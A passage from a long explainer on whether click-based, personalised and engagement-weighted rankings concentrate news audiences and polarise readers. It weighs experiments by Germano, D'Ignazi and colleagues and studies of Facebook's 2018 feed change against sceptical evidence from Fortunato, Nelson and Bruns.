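The dip from 76% with eight dog photos to 71% with three goes against the theory, but the mix of participants probably explains it. People stated their preference only after the random assignment, so the researchers couldn't balance the groups, and the group with eight dog photos happened to get many more dog people. When Germano and colleagues simulated all the groups with the same mix, using preferences estimated from the data, the dog share rose from 47% with seventeen dog photos to 60%, 67% and 75% as the number of dog photos fell. The comparison between seventeen photos and three doesn't need this correction, because dog people made up 55% of both groups.

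A more serious problem is that each live figure seems to come from a single run. The paper describes one group of about 100 people for each mix of photos and mentions no repeats. Everyone in a live group chose from a list that earlier members had arranged, so a few unusual early clicks could have influenced many later ones. This may have happened in the group with twelve dog photos, where the observed share was 13 percentage points above the average of simulations with the same mix of participants. Luck could also explain the 18-point gap between the groups with seventeen and three photos, though that would be unlikely if the 197 people had chosen independently.

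The starting order also complicates the comparison between live and fixed lists. Most participants with a preference liked dogs, and the dogs started at the bottom, so almost any ranking that learned from clicks would have raised them. When there were three dog photos, they started in the last three places, where they had the most room to rise. The drop from 71% to 53% as the number of dog photos rose is better evidence for the few-get-richer effect than the gap between live and fixed lists.

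### From photos to news

Unlike a news story, an animal photo has no publisher with longtime readers. The list was also awkward to use, which probably made position matter more than it does on a news site. Germano and colleagues estimated *b* at 1.22, so the top button was 44 times as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one in twentieth place.

Some of the same researchers later measured position bias with real articles in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025). For each of four political topics, they asked 432 Americans to choose one of ten articles about the same event. The articles appeared in random order, each with a headline and a left, centre or right label. The researchers estimated *b* at 1.09, which makes the top article only about twice as likely to get a click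 as the bottom one.

The weaker bias would shrink the few-get-richer effect but not remove it. If every reader were indifferent, the 2019 formula would eventually give a class of 3 items out of 20 about 83% of the clicks with *b* at 1.22, and 68% with *b* at 1.09. The other 17 items would together get 17% and 32%, respectively.

In the same data, people preferred articles that matched their own political stance. If they had ignored politics, a fifth of their clicks would have gone to such articles. People with strong left or right views chose them about one and a half times as often as that, and people in the centre chose them about twice as often.

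The team also ran live rankings with new participants, this time with three separate runs per topic. When everyone saw the same list, ranked only by clicks, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of ten, while far-left articles averaged 6.0 and far-right ones 7.7. Participants' views leaned towards the extremes, so the centrist articles may have ranked highest because they were the second choice of people on both sides. Every stance had two articles, though, so these runs can't show whether a stance with fewer articles would have done better.

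*A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 370 Americans made the same kind of choice. With all topics combined, both ingredients of the effect, an article's position and its political stance, helped to predict clicks. Position added nothing statistically significant on climate change, and neither did stance on immigration. Some participants also saw counts of likes and shares, which the researchers had assigned at random. Swapping the lowest counts for the highest roughly tripled an article's chance of a click, while moving it from the bottom to the top raised the chance about two and a half times. A site that displays such counts might therefore lift a small group of outlets further once it began to rise, but the lists in this experiment did not update, and each stance again had two articles.

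Experiments with photos directly support the few-get-richer effect, but experiments with news support only its components. A direct test with news would show people real outlets, vary the number on each side, and repeat every live ranking several times.

### Misinformation and partial bans

Germano and Sobbrio's main worry is misinformation. A false report could get extra traffic because few sites carry it, provided enough readers are inclined to believe it. They cite an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow that search engines and social media supplied more than 60% of visits to American fake news sites before the 2016 election. That is consistent with their account, but also with people simply sharing the stories with their friends.

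Germano and colleagues add that banning some of these sites could backfire. In the worked example, three dissenting sites get 14% of the traffic. If a regulator removed two of them, the third would get about 38% of the traffic to the remaining eighteen sites. Removing all three would end the problem, at least on that search engine.

This prediction assumes that the ban doesn't change readers' tastes and that fans of the banned sites accept the surviving site as a replacement. Some readers might instead follow their favourite site elsewhere, and others might trust the surviving site less after seeing similar ones banned. Neither paper tests the prediction on a real ban.

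### When popularity helps readers find the truth

The same process can help a site that is right when most sites are wrong. Suppose only one site has the correct answer and 55% of readers have a correct hunch. Replacing 0.45 with 0.55 in the example's equation gives that site half of all traffic, compared with 18% under random order.

Whether ranking by clicks beats random order overall depends on how often each side is right. Germano and Sobbrio's 2019 result applies when the majority report is a better guide than a reader's own hunch and readers can usually recognise it. In that case, ranking by clicks leads more late readers to a correct site than random order does if like-minded preference is weak. In the worked example, even a lone dissenting site loses all its traffic when γ, the strength of that preference, is below about 0.10.

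With a stronger preference, ranking by clicks can send more readers to correct sites when the sites are less accurate, and fewer when they are more accurate. Suppose γ stays at 0.33, hunches are right 55% of the time, and each of the 20 sites is independently right 70% of the time. Ranking by clicks then sends about 95% of readers to a correct site, compared with 83% under random order (counting ten-to-ten ties as a coin toss). Usually between four and nine sites are wrong, and they lose their traffic. If each site is right 95% of the time instead, often just one or two are wrong, and they rise to the top. Only 79% of readers then reach a correct site, compared with 90% under random order.

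In this example, readers therefore end up worse informed when more sites are accurate. The result depends on wrong hunches staying as common as before, even though nearly every site now contradicts them. If better reporting also improved people's hunches, fewer readers would be torn and the wrong sites would gain less.

### Correcting for the size of a side

Germano and colleagues suggest that a search engine could remove the effect by tracking how many items each class has and using clicks in a way that doesn't depend on that number. Germano and Sobbrio knew of no search engine that did this when they wrote in 2018 and 2019.

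One simple version would multiply each click by the number of sites on the clicked site's side before adding it to the score. A click on the lone dissenting site would count once, and a click on a majority site nineteen times. In the worked example, this gives the same result as if each side had ten sites. The dissenting side then gets no traffic, however many sites it has, because the majority side has more willing readers and the ranking still amplifies that advantage. To give the dissenting side the 15% it gets under random order, a search engine would also have to correct for position bias.

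The effect also complicates the random promotion of unproven items. Germano and colleagues warn that adding more items from a rarely seen class could reduce the total clicks on that class, because the items would compete for the same interested readers and might not rise far in the ranking. An operator might therefore learn more by promoting one or two at a time.

Each of these corrections requires the operator to sort outlets into sides. That is fairly easy for a yes-or-no question about a vaccine, but most news has more than two sides, and an outlet may take different sides on different stories.

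## The case that personalised and engagement-weighted rankings pull audiences apart

In the rankings described so far, every reader saw the same list, so the clicks of readers who disagreed pushed it in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Many search engines and feeds instead give each person a different list, based on what that person or similar people clicked before. Critics of personalised ranking are more worried that people on the left and right will stop seeing the same news than that a few outlets will attract everyone.

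### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The American internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" and used it as the title of a 2011 book. In the spring of 2010, while oil was leaking from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news about the spill, and the other got information for investors. Pariser also noticed that his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from his liberal friends.

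Pariser thought filter bubbles were worse than partisan newspapers and cable channels because each person is alone in their bubble, can't see what it leaves out, and never chose to enter it. Someone who buys a conservative newspaper knows that it is conservative, but people using a search engine may assume that everyone gets the same results.

One pair of searches is weak evidence of political division. Pariser described both friends as left-leaning women from the north-eastern United States, so political differences probably don't explain why their results differed.

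The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a related worry in *Republic.com* (2001), before personalised feeds existed. He was thinking mainly of people who filter the news themselves to make a "Daily Me", a personal newspaper with only the topics and opinions they like. Sunstein argued that citizens of a democracy need to come across things they would not have chosen and to share some experiences. He also expected people who hear mostly from their own side to become more extreme. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues in Colorado in 2005, small groups of liberals became more liberal after discussing climate change and other issues, and groups of conservatives became more conservative.

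Sunstein's early worry is closer to what people now call an echo chamber, where people meet mostly views they already share, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is the narrowed view a user gets when an algorithm selects what they see. A man who reads one partisan newspaper in print can be in an echo chamber with no algorithm involved. If his feed stops showing him politics because he keeps clicking on football, he is in a filter bubble, even though the feed isn't repeating his opinions. A platform can remove a filter bubble by changing its ranking, but that won't help much with an echo chamber that readers have built for themselves.

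### How personalisation separates two groups

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026, *Journal of Public Economics*) describes personalisation with a single number, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. The algorithm sorts readers into a left group and a right group and keeps a ranking for each. In the left group's ranking, a click from a left reader adds 1 to an item's score, and a click from a right reader adds only 1 − λ. The two rankings are identical when λ is 0, and each depends only on its own group's clicks when λ is 1.

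Suppose there are two outlets, one on each side, and two equally large groups of readers. Each group finds its own side's outlet 1.5 times as appealing as the other, so it would give that outlet 60% of its clicks if the ranking had no influence. Call the share it actually gives *p*, and the outlet's score in that group's ranking *r*. Under the click rule used earlier, where α is the strength of position bias, the two settle where

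**p/(1 − p) = 1.5 × [r/(1 − r)]ᵅ and r = [p + (1 − λ)(1 − p)] ÷ (2 − λ)**

The table gives *p*, the share of each group's clicks that goes to its own side.

| Weight of the other group's clicks (1 − λ) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared ranking) | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 84% |
| 0 (full personalisation) | 69% | 100% |

With a shared ranking, the groups' clicks balance and the outlets end up level. The groups still read differently because each prefers its own side, but the ranking doesn't widen the gap. With full personalisation, the other group's clicks no longer offset a group's preference. Its clicks lift its favourite outlet, which then gets more clicks for being higher. When α is 1, this continues until neither group reads the other side at all, but even a tenth of a vote from the other group prevents that.

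In a more detailed model, Germano and colleagues show that the gap between what the two groups read grows as λ rises. People also like and share more items, because they see more that they agree with. A platform that wants more activity therefore has a reason to personalise, even if nobody there wants to divide its users.

### Facts and tastes

Whether personalisation does harm depends partly on what people are looking for. Germano and Sobbrio distinguish questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as whether to vaccinate a child, from matters of taste, such as where to have dinner. For restaurants, clicks from people with similar tastes are a better guide than everyone's clicks. But clicks from every group are useful evidence about the vaccine, so a ranking that ignores half of them has less to learn from.

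This is a loss only if the clicks are informative. In Germano and Sobbrio's model, a shared ranking tends to beat a personalised one under much the same conditions in which it beats random order, namely when readers' own information is good enough and their preference for like-minded news is weak enough. When clicks mislead people, personalisation limits how far the error spreads, but random order may limit it further. So for factual questions, either a shared ranking or random order is often better than a personalised ranking.

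Personalisation can also lead fairly similar people to read different websites, which can push their beliefs apart. In the two-group version, readers who nearly agree get different lists if their hunches fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. Political news involves both preferences and facts. A conservative may reasonably prefer conservative commentary on taxes, but the unemployment rate is the same for everyone.

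### When a like counts for more than a click

Feeds also count engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments. In their main model, Germano and colleagues study what happens when a platform gives engagement more weight. The model applies even if everyone sees the same list.

Readers in this model want to know where something lies on a scale, such as how much good a vaccine does. Their hunches and the news items' messages each follow a bell curve centred on the truth. Before clicking, a reader can tell only which side of the middle of the scale an item is on. Most readers favour items on their own side, but some deliberately check the other side and some follow the ranking.

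After clicking, the reader sees the exact message and may like or share it. Only active readers do so, and only when the message is within half a standard deviation of their own hunch. Readers with extreme hunches are more likely to be active. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance of being active is 12% for a reader whose hunch is half a standard deviation from the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

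Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each like or share adds a further η (eta). With η at 100, an article liked by a tenth of its readers gains an average of 11 points per click, while one liked by a hundredth gains 2. The better-liked article can therefore rank higher with a fifth as many clicks. Moderate articles are at a disadvantage because the people who agree with them seldom like or share them.

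Germano and colleagues simulated this with η at 0 and at 100. They also tried a version in which moderate and extreme readers are equally likely to be active.

| Who likes and shares | Weight of a like (η) | Average distance from the truth | Gap between left and right readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with extreme views | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Mostly people with extreme views | 100 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
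| All readers equally | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| All readers equally | 100 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

In the first case, extreme items take clicks from accurate ones, which Germano and colleagues call "crowding out the truth". In the second, the same weight shifts clicks towards accurate items, because most people's hunches are near the truth and most likes therefore go to items near the truth. Engagement rises in both cases, so a platform that looks only at its activity figures would make the same choice in both.

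The harm therefore depends on which users like the items. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the two ends of the political spectrum shared a disproportionate amount of the political news, but not of the sport, entertainment and travel news. By this account, weighting engagement heavily is a problem for politics but may improve film recommendations.

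Readers may also get an exaggerated picture of their opponents. When extreme items rank high on both sides, a left-wing reader who clicks on something from the right is more likely to see an extreme example. The sociologist Chris Bail has compared social media to a prism that distorts people's view of one another in this way.

"Misinformation" here means only the average distance between what people click and the truth. Germano and colleagues assume that the truth sits at the centre of opinion, so moderate articles are the accurate ones. They also consider a case in which the truth lies far from the point that readers treat as neutral. In that case, well-informed readers like and share most, and a larger η brings people closer to the truth. Personalisation makes almost no difference to misinformation, because it mainly replaces clicks on the other side's items with clicks on equally inaccurate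 items from the reader's own side.

The sizes in the table are hard to interpret because the paper describes position bias in two ways that don't match. According to the text, moving an item up one place can nearly double its chance of a click, but the formula spreads that factor over the whole list, so the top item is less than twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. A bias that weak couldn't move the average distance from 2.4 to 3.6, so the simulations presumably used a stronger one. The proofs assume only that there is some position bias and that an item's average rank improves linearly with its popularity. The simulations support the assumption of linearity.

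### A tax on likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", which a platform would pay on every like or share. Users who like extreme posts affect what other people see, and the tax would give the platform a financial reason to care about that, which it now lacks. A regulator could count likes and shares fairly easily, whereas a tax on misinformation would require somebody to decide what was false.

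The paper describes the platform gradually lowering η as the tax rises, but the model's own equations give a sudden change. Each reader clicks exactly once, so the number of clicks is fixed. If the platform values a like as much as a click, and the tax takes a fraction τ (tau) of that value, then

**platform's gain = clicks + (1 − τ) × likes**

As long as the tax rate τ is below 1, the platform still wants as many likes as possible and keeps η high. Once τ passes 1, likes cost more than they bring in, so the platform sets η to zero. A tax of 50% would therefore raise money without changing η. A real platform might respond more gradually, since its ranking also affects how long people stay and how much they click.

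A uniform tax would also fall on likes for recipes and restaurant reviews, where weighting engagement may be useful. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing only topics such as politics and health, or setting a higher tax on the kinds of engagement that come mostly from the extremes. They also suggest limiting the advertising income from posts that spread very widely. A platform might respond to any of these measures by personalising more, which also raises engagement, so they think a regulator may need to watch both personalisation and engagement weighting.

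### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said that news people shared and talked about would get a boost, while news they only read would reach fewer people. Internal documents made public in 2021 show that the algorithm also ranked posts higher if it predicted that a user would reshare them and set off further reactions among friends. In the model's terms, η rose. Personalisation rose too, because Facebook multiplied the value of some content and reactions from people who weren't friends by only 0.3 to 0.5.

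Germano and colleagues used surveys to test whether the new algorithm affected political views. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group the algorithm affected more with the change in a group it affected less. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change in the first group is the effect of the algorithm.

For Italy, the researchers used 26,558 interviews conducted by the polling company Ipsos from June 2017 to June 2018. The survey didn't ask about Facebook, which about 60% of Italians used at the time, so they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. The main outcome was whether people placed themselves on the left, the right or either extreme, rather than in the centre, centre-left or centre-right. For a smaller set of interviews, the researchers also measured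 affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility to others. They inferred this from how likely people said they were to vote for each party.

The American data came from the Pew Research Center and included questions about particular platforms. The researchers compared how often Facebook users and users of other social media called themselves very liberal or very conservative, using three surveys from January 2016 to August 2017 and three from May 2018 to July 2019.

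These estimates use the fullest set of controls, which account for differences between regions in each survey. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Level before the change | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: not moderate | 36% | +4.6 points | 1.3 to 7.9 |
| Italy: affective polarisation score | 1.21 | +0.067 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| US: very liberal or very conservative | 19% | +7.2 points | 0.6 to 13.9 |

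The effect on affective polarisation is small. The paper's text reports it as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but its table lists a standard deviation of 0.57, which makes the effect about 0.12 of a standard deviation.

In Italy the two groups moved in parallel before the change, which supports the comparison. But the country held a general election in March 2018, at about the time the effect on ideology first became clear, in the third month after Facebook's update. The election could easily have had different effects on people who followed politics online and those who watched it on television. Germano and colleagues dropped the interviews from January to March and extended the later period to December 2018, and the estimates held up (5.0 points and 0.080). This check addresses the campaign itself but not any lasting effect of the result.

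The American comparison is more direct because it identifies Facebook users, but it is less precise. Before the change, Facebook users were about 5 points less likely than the comparison group to hold very liberal or very conservative views, after allowing for background characteristics. Afterwards they were about 2 points more likely. Without the 2016 surveys, the estimated shift stays between 7 and 8 points, but the 95% range includes zero. The membership of the groups may also have changed, because some people left Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke in March 2018. If moderates were more likely to leave, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their views.

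Even if Facebook's update caused the whole shift, the surveys can't separate the effect of the weight on engagement from the effect of the extra weight on friends. They also don't show what anyone saw or clicked, so the steps between the algorithm and people's politics remain a guess. Experiments that changed individual users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election found no detectable effect on attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short, and that changing a few people's feeds leaves out the effect of everyone else's likes.

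### Live rankings with real articles

D'Ignazi and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested the mechanism with real news articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The 432 Americans whose position bias they measured at 1.09 could also read the article they had chosen, and then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

About 50% of participants with strong left-wing views and 47% of those with strong right-wing views would have liked or shared the article. The figure was between 30% and 40% for everyone else. Germano and colleagues assume a much stronger version of this pattern in their model, where people near the middle hardly ever like anything.

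The researchers used all their measurements to simulate four rankings, with and without full personalisation and with and without a reward of 100 points for a like or share. Personalisation widened the gap between left and right readers more than the reward did. It also made people's reading more extreme. Its effect was about the same as the reward's for gender and vaccination, and larger for immigration and climate change. The two together had the largest effect on every topic.

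They then recruited 1,534 people for live rankings, but tested only two of the four versions. One was the shared list described earlier, ordered by clicks alone. The other had separate lists for left, centre and right participants, with the full reward for likes and shares. Each version ran three times per topic, with about 250 choices in each run. The table shows the average place, out of ten, that each kind of article reached.

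| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised with reward: left readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised with reward: centre readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised with reward: right readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles ranked high in the shared list, which suggests that ranking by clicks doesn't favour extreme news by itself, at least when left-wing and right-wing readers click on the same list. When each group had its own list and the reward was added, extreme-right articles came first for right-wing readers. The left-wing readers' list changed less. Moderate-left articles came first, and centrist ones were still just ahead of extreme-left ones.

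Among both left- and right-leaning participants, clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20%, while clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%. It is unclear from the paper whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Centrist participants' choices changed little. Reading became more extreme on all four topics, though not significantly for climate change, and the gap between left and right readers grew on every topic except gender.

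The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat every click as independent. As with the animal photos, early clicks in a run influenced later ones, so each topic's comparison is effectively of three runs with three others. The results broadly agree with the simulations, which makes a fluke less likely.

Because D'Ignazi and colleagues switched on personalisation and the reward together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Only the simulations separate them. The reward was also large enough for a single like to outweigh 100 clicks, so likes and shares largely decided the order. The 20% figure is evidence that the mechanism can work on people, but not an estimate of the effect on any real platform.

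"Extreme" overstates the slant of some of these articles. The labels came from Ground News, which rates outlets on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined its "left" with "far left" and its "right" with "far right". Participants often judged articles in these combined groups to be moderate. They had also stated their own position on the topic just before choosing, which may have prompted some to pick a matching label.

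The shared list also suited some readers better than others. Participants leaned slightly left, and right-leaning articles ended up near the bottom, where right-wing readers had to scroll down to find them. Personalisation moved those articles up for the people who wanted them. This made the two sides' reading less alike, but it also gave the smaller side a list that reflected its own choices.

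## The case that search spreads attention and readers decide the rest

Sceptics of the arguments so far think rankings play a smaller role in what people read, for two reasons. People search for so many different things that no site can come first for all of them. Many readers also have favourite news outlets that they would visit wherever a search engine ranked them.

### How much traffic should links bring?

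Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested Googlearchy, Hindman's idea that search engines keep popular sites on top. They predicted how fast a site's traffic would rise with the number of links to it if people only followed links, and if they only searched. Then they compared both predictions with real traffic.

If people only follow links, a site with ten times as many links pointing to it should get about ten times as many visits, because people have ten times as many chances to come across it. Fortunato and colleagues checked this by using PageRank to estimate such visits. In two partial copies of the web, with 81 million and 49 million pages, average PageRank rose roughly in proportion to the number of incoming links.

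For the search-only case, they used Cho and Roy's method with new measurements. A page's position in a list sorted by PageRank was proportional to its PageRank to the power −1.1. In logs of 7 million AltaVista searches from the autumn of 2001, clicks were proportional to position to the power −1.6. Multiplying the two exponents implies that traffic rises with links to the power of about 1.8, somewhat below Cho and Roy's 2.25.

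The researchers collected data on 28,164 sites. They picked most of them at random through a Yahoo service and added 2,040 from among the busiest sites. Yahoo also supplied the number of links to each site's main page. Three months of traffic figures came from Alexa, whose browser toolbar recorded which sites its users visited. Over much of the range, traffic rose with the number of links raised to the power of about 0.8, but it levelled off among the most-linked sites.

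| | Power | Traffic of a site with ten times the links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 10 times |
| People only search (new measurements) | 1.8 | 63 times |
| People only search (Cho and Roy) | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Real traffic | about 0.8 | 6 times |

By this model, popular sites therefore got less traffic than they would have in a web without search engines. But if traffic grows as the number of links to the power of 0.8, a site with a thousand times as many links as another still gets about 250 times the traffic. Indiana University's announcement, *Researchers throttle notion of search engine dominance*, said that search engines "are not biased towards well-known Web sites", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

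### Why the most popular site is usually missing

Cho and Roy's model in effect gives every searcher the same list of every page on the web, ranked by popularity. A real search engine lists only pages that match the query. Someone searching for how to fix a particular washing machine, or for the candidates in a local council election, will probably not see the most popular site on the web, because it has nothing on the subject.

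Suppose there are 1,000 sites, and each search matches one site in a hundred at random. The search engine lists the matches with the most popular first. The most popular site and the tenth most popular site are each missing from 99% of the lists. When the tenth does match, it comes first unless one of the nine more popular sites matches too, so it tops 91% of the lists it appears in. The table uses the click pattern from the AltaVista logs.

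| Site's overall popularity | Clicks per 100 on the top site, same list for everyone | Clicks per 100 on the top site, varied searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.5 | 94 |
| 100th | 0.06 | 54 |
| 1,000th | 0.002 | 3 |

Varied searches almost eliminate the differences among the leading sites, though the least popular site still does badly. As searches get narrower, this effect extends further down the list.

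A real search can match anywhere from one page to hundreds of millions. Fortunato and colleagues measured this spread in 200,000 AltaVista queries, then simulated 4.5 million searches on a web of a million pages. Simulated and real traffic followed the same curve across a 10,000-fold range in the number of links. The researchers had to shift the simulated curve to lay it over the data because the real web was about 10,000 times larger, so the curves match in shape but not in amount of traffic.

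The model also accounts for why clicks level off among the most popular pages. In a preprint of the same work, *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) calculated that even the broadest query in their sample matched only about a tenth of the pages in Google's index. On average, then, only one of the ten most popular pages would match even that query, so all ten should get about the same number of clicks.

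This is good evidence that Cho and Roy's model of a search-only web was too pessimistic, but weaker evidence about what search engines do. Alexa counted every visit, including those from bookmarks and links in emails, so the real traffic curve doesn't isolate the effect of search. Its toolbar users may not have been typical. Another possible explanation the researchers mention is that people may not bother to link to sites that search engines already make easy to find. That would change the relationship between links and traffic even if searchers behaved exactly as Cho and Roy assumed.

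The traffic data is also a snapshot, like Hindman's map of links, so it can't show whether any site's lead was growing.

### A separate race on every topic

Germano and Sobbrio accept that varied searches may spread traffic across the web as a whole, but argue that the rich-get-richer dynamic can still operate among sites on the same topic. If thousands of people search for whether a vaccine is safe, they see much the same sites. If their clicks follow the pattern seen on AltaVista, the first result gets 40 times as many as the tenth, and those clicks can affect the next ranking for that search. Google's Navboost works at this level because it counts clicks separately for each query.

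Both sides can be right. If 1,000 sites were divided evenly among 100 equally popular topics, and one site took all the clicks on each topic, no site would have more than 1% of the total traffic. Judged by the largest site's share, traffic would look widely spread. But nine in ten sites would have no visitors, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90, and everyone who looked up a given topic would end up at the same site.

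For the same reason, the measured power of 0.8 doesn't show that α, the strength of position bias in Germano and Sobbrio's model, is below 1. α describes how people choose among sites that answer the same question, whereas the 0.8 comes from pooling sites on every subject. It could be that low even if early leads grew within each subject.

The query-diversity argument also applies less well to news than to washing machines. Fortunato and colleagues assume that a popular page is no more likely than an unpopular one to match a query. But a national newspaper covers hundreds of subjects, so it matches far more searches than a local site. If the newspaper led on 30 of the 100 topics in the example, it would get 30% of all traffic.

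### Habit, brands and money

The sceptics also argue that a few outlets would dominate the news even without rankings. *The Enduring Popularity of Legacy Journalism* (Nelson, 2020) uses Comscore's measurements of the US audiences of 1,645 news sites and groups of sites. In March 2019, 232 million people visited at least one of them. About 146 million visited CNN, 142 million the combined Yahoo and HuffPost network, and 132 million USA Today. MinnPost, a local news site in Minnesota, had 35,000 visitors and ranked 703rd.

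Nelson gives several reasons why established outlets stay ahead:

- People carry their habits from one medium to another, so someone who reads *The New York Times* in print is likely to read it online instead of looking for something new.
- Readers often take popularity as a sign of quality.
- Large publishers can afford to test headlines and personalise their sites.
- They can also produce much more. *The Washington Post* published about 500 stories a day, while LevittownNow.com, a local site in Pennsylvania, published about 50 a week.

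At those rates, the *Post* publishes 70 times as many stories as LevittownNow.com, so it has many more chances to match a search even if the search engine does not favour it.

In the year to September 2019, 66 of the 100 most popular sites belonged to brands that began in print, radio or television. This is weaker support for habit than it seems, because Nelson classified only the top 100. If two-thirds of all the sites were also old brands, being old would have given them no advantage. Within the top 100, old brands were not significantly larger than new ones (the correlation was 0.08). Four of the ten biggest started online, including Yahoo-HuffPost and Microsoft News, which both carry many other publishers' stories.

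Nelson also doesn't separate the effects of habit and rankings. He thinks social media algorithms favour familiar brands, and some of the research he cites on popularity and quality involves "most read" lists. The Comscore figures show that audiences are concentrated, but people who blame rankings and people who blame habit would both expect that.

### Small audiences that are also less loyal

A pattern called double jeopardy is better evidence that concentration can arise without a ranking algorithm. Small brands have fewer customers than large ones, and those customers are also less loyal. A small news site has fewer visitors, and they each come less often or spend less time there. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Current Issue Summary*, the idea goes back to work by McPhee in 1963 and has few exceptions.

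Familiarity alone can give a big outlet more reads per visitor than an equally good small one. Suppose 100 people each read ten news stories a month. All of them know the big outlet, but only 20 also know the small one, and those 20 like both equally and split their reading evenly. The big outlet gets 900 reads from 100 people, or nine each, while the small one gets 100 reads from 20 people, or five each. The small outlet therefore has a fifth of the big one's visitors but only a ninth of its traffic.

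Researchers had already found double jeopardy, in which outlets with smaller audiences also have less loyal ones, in newspapers and television. McDowell and Dick (2005) then looked for it in radio in *Revealing a Double Jeopardy Effect in Radio Station Audience Behavior*, measuring loyalty partly by how many listeners tuned in to only one station. None of these media is reordered after every click, so a ranking algorithm need not be the reason a small news site has few visitors and less loyal ones.

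Harsh Taneja, an advertising researcher at the University of Illinois, found a moderate double-jeopardy effect online, according to WARC, a marketing research company. He used a year of monthly figures on desktop use of the 2,000 most popular US websites.

This makes it harder to believe that small outlets thrive on devoted readers. Taneja and Nelson studied a case where such devotion seemed likely, the "fake news" sites of the 2016 US election. FuJo's *"Fake News" Audiences are Small and Disloyal* reports that visitors to those sites were mostly heavy internet users with time to look at many sources. People who spent less time online tended to stay with established outlets.

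But double jeopardy doesn't refute the few-get-richer effect, which depends on how many outlets are on a side, not on how many visitors each one has. A reader can consistently want stories that cast doubt on vaccines without caring which site they come from.

CNN was famous before search engines existed, but a newer site may be familiar to readers because it ranked high in its early years. A survey of its readers today would show a strong habit of visiting the site, but not how that habit began.

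### Doubts about filter bubbles

The media researcher Axel Bruns similarly argues in his book *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019) that people have severely overstated the influence of filter bubbles and echo chambers. His conference paper *It's Not the Technology, Stupid* (2019) calls the worry a moral panic that distracts from the social causes of political polarisation.

Bruns starts with search, the subject of Eli Pariser's story about the two "BP" searches. Three research teams compared the results that different people, or invented user profiles, got for the same searches on Google or Google News. The results were very similar, and large differences appeared only between countries or languages. One team, Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis, worried about the opposite problem, because Google News sent most people to the same four or five major outlets. This similarity is evidence against filter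 bubbles in search, but people who worry about concentration would also expect it.

Bruns points out that people don't choose their Facebook friends mainly for their politics. Relatives, colleagues and old schoolmates post in the same feed, and some share news from the other political side. He cites Reuters Institute survey data in which social media users came across more news sources than non-users. That comparison can't show that social media caused the difference, since the two groups may have differed in other ways.

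Bruns also thinks researchers find echo chambers because they look where people are already arguing. A study of Twitter found strong divisions in discussions of Obamacare, gun control and abortion, but not of *Game of Thrones*. Even on divisive subjects, the results depend on what researchers count. In a study of climate change discussions on Twitter, people mostly followed and retweeted their own side but often mentioned their opponents by name.

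Even the most partisan users encounter other views. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2011 that visitors to the most conservative American sites were more likely than the average internet user to read *The New York Times*. Bruns reasons that they need to know what their opponents say in order to attack it. He would rather ask why they reject opposing views when they see them, a problem a more varied feed would not solve.

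Much of Bruns's argument concerns bubbles that shut out nearly everything else, and he argues convincingly that these are rare. But a ranking can push people apart without isolating them. In the earlier example of two groups and two outlets, full personalisation widened the gap between the groups. With an α of 0.5, each group still gave the other side's outlet nearly a third of its clicks, so Bruns would find no bubble.

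### Three questions that divide the four views

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions that researchers can test:

1. **Does an early lead compound?** People who expect click-based rankings to concentrate attention think that it can, even between equally good items. If the sceptics are right, leading outlets are ahead mostly because they are better, richer or more familiar. An experimenter can find out by giving one of two equal items a head start and seeing whether the gap grows.
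2. **Do search engines, aggregators and other intermediaries concentrate news traffic?** Hindman expected search to favour the largest sites, while Fortunato and colleagues think it spreads visits more widely than links do. The few-get-richer effect would instead help whichever side has few outlets, and these need not be large. The relevant comparison is between the traffic that intermediaries send to outlets and the traffic that outlets get when readers come to them directly.
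3. **Do algorithms or readers produce partisan news diets?** Critics of personalised and engagement-weighted rankings think that algorithms do much of the work. Bruns puts more weight on selective exposure, which is people's own choice of agreeable sources, with or without a ranking algorithm. Telling the two apart requires records of what a ranking showed people as well as what they clicked.

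## Whether an early lead compounds

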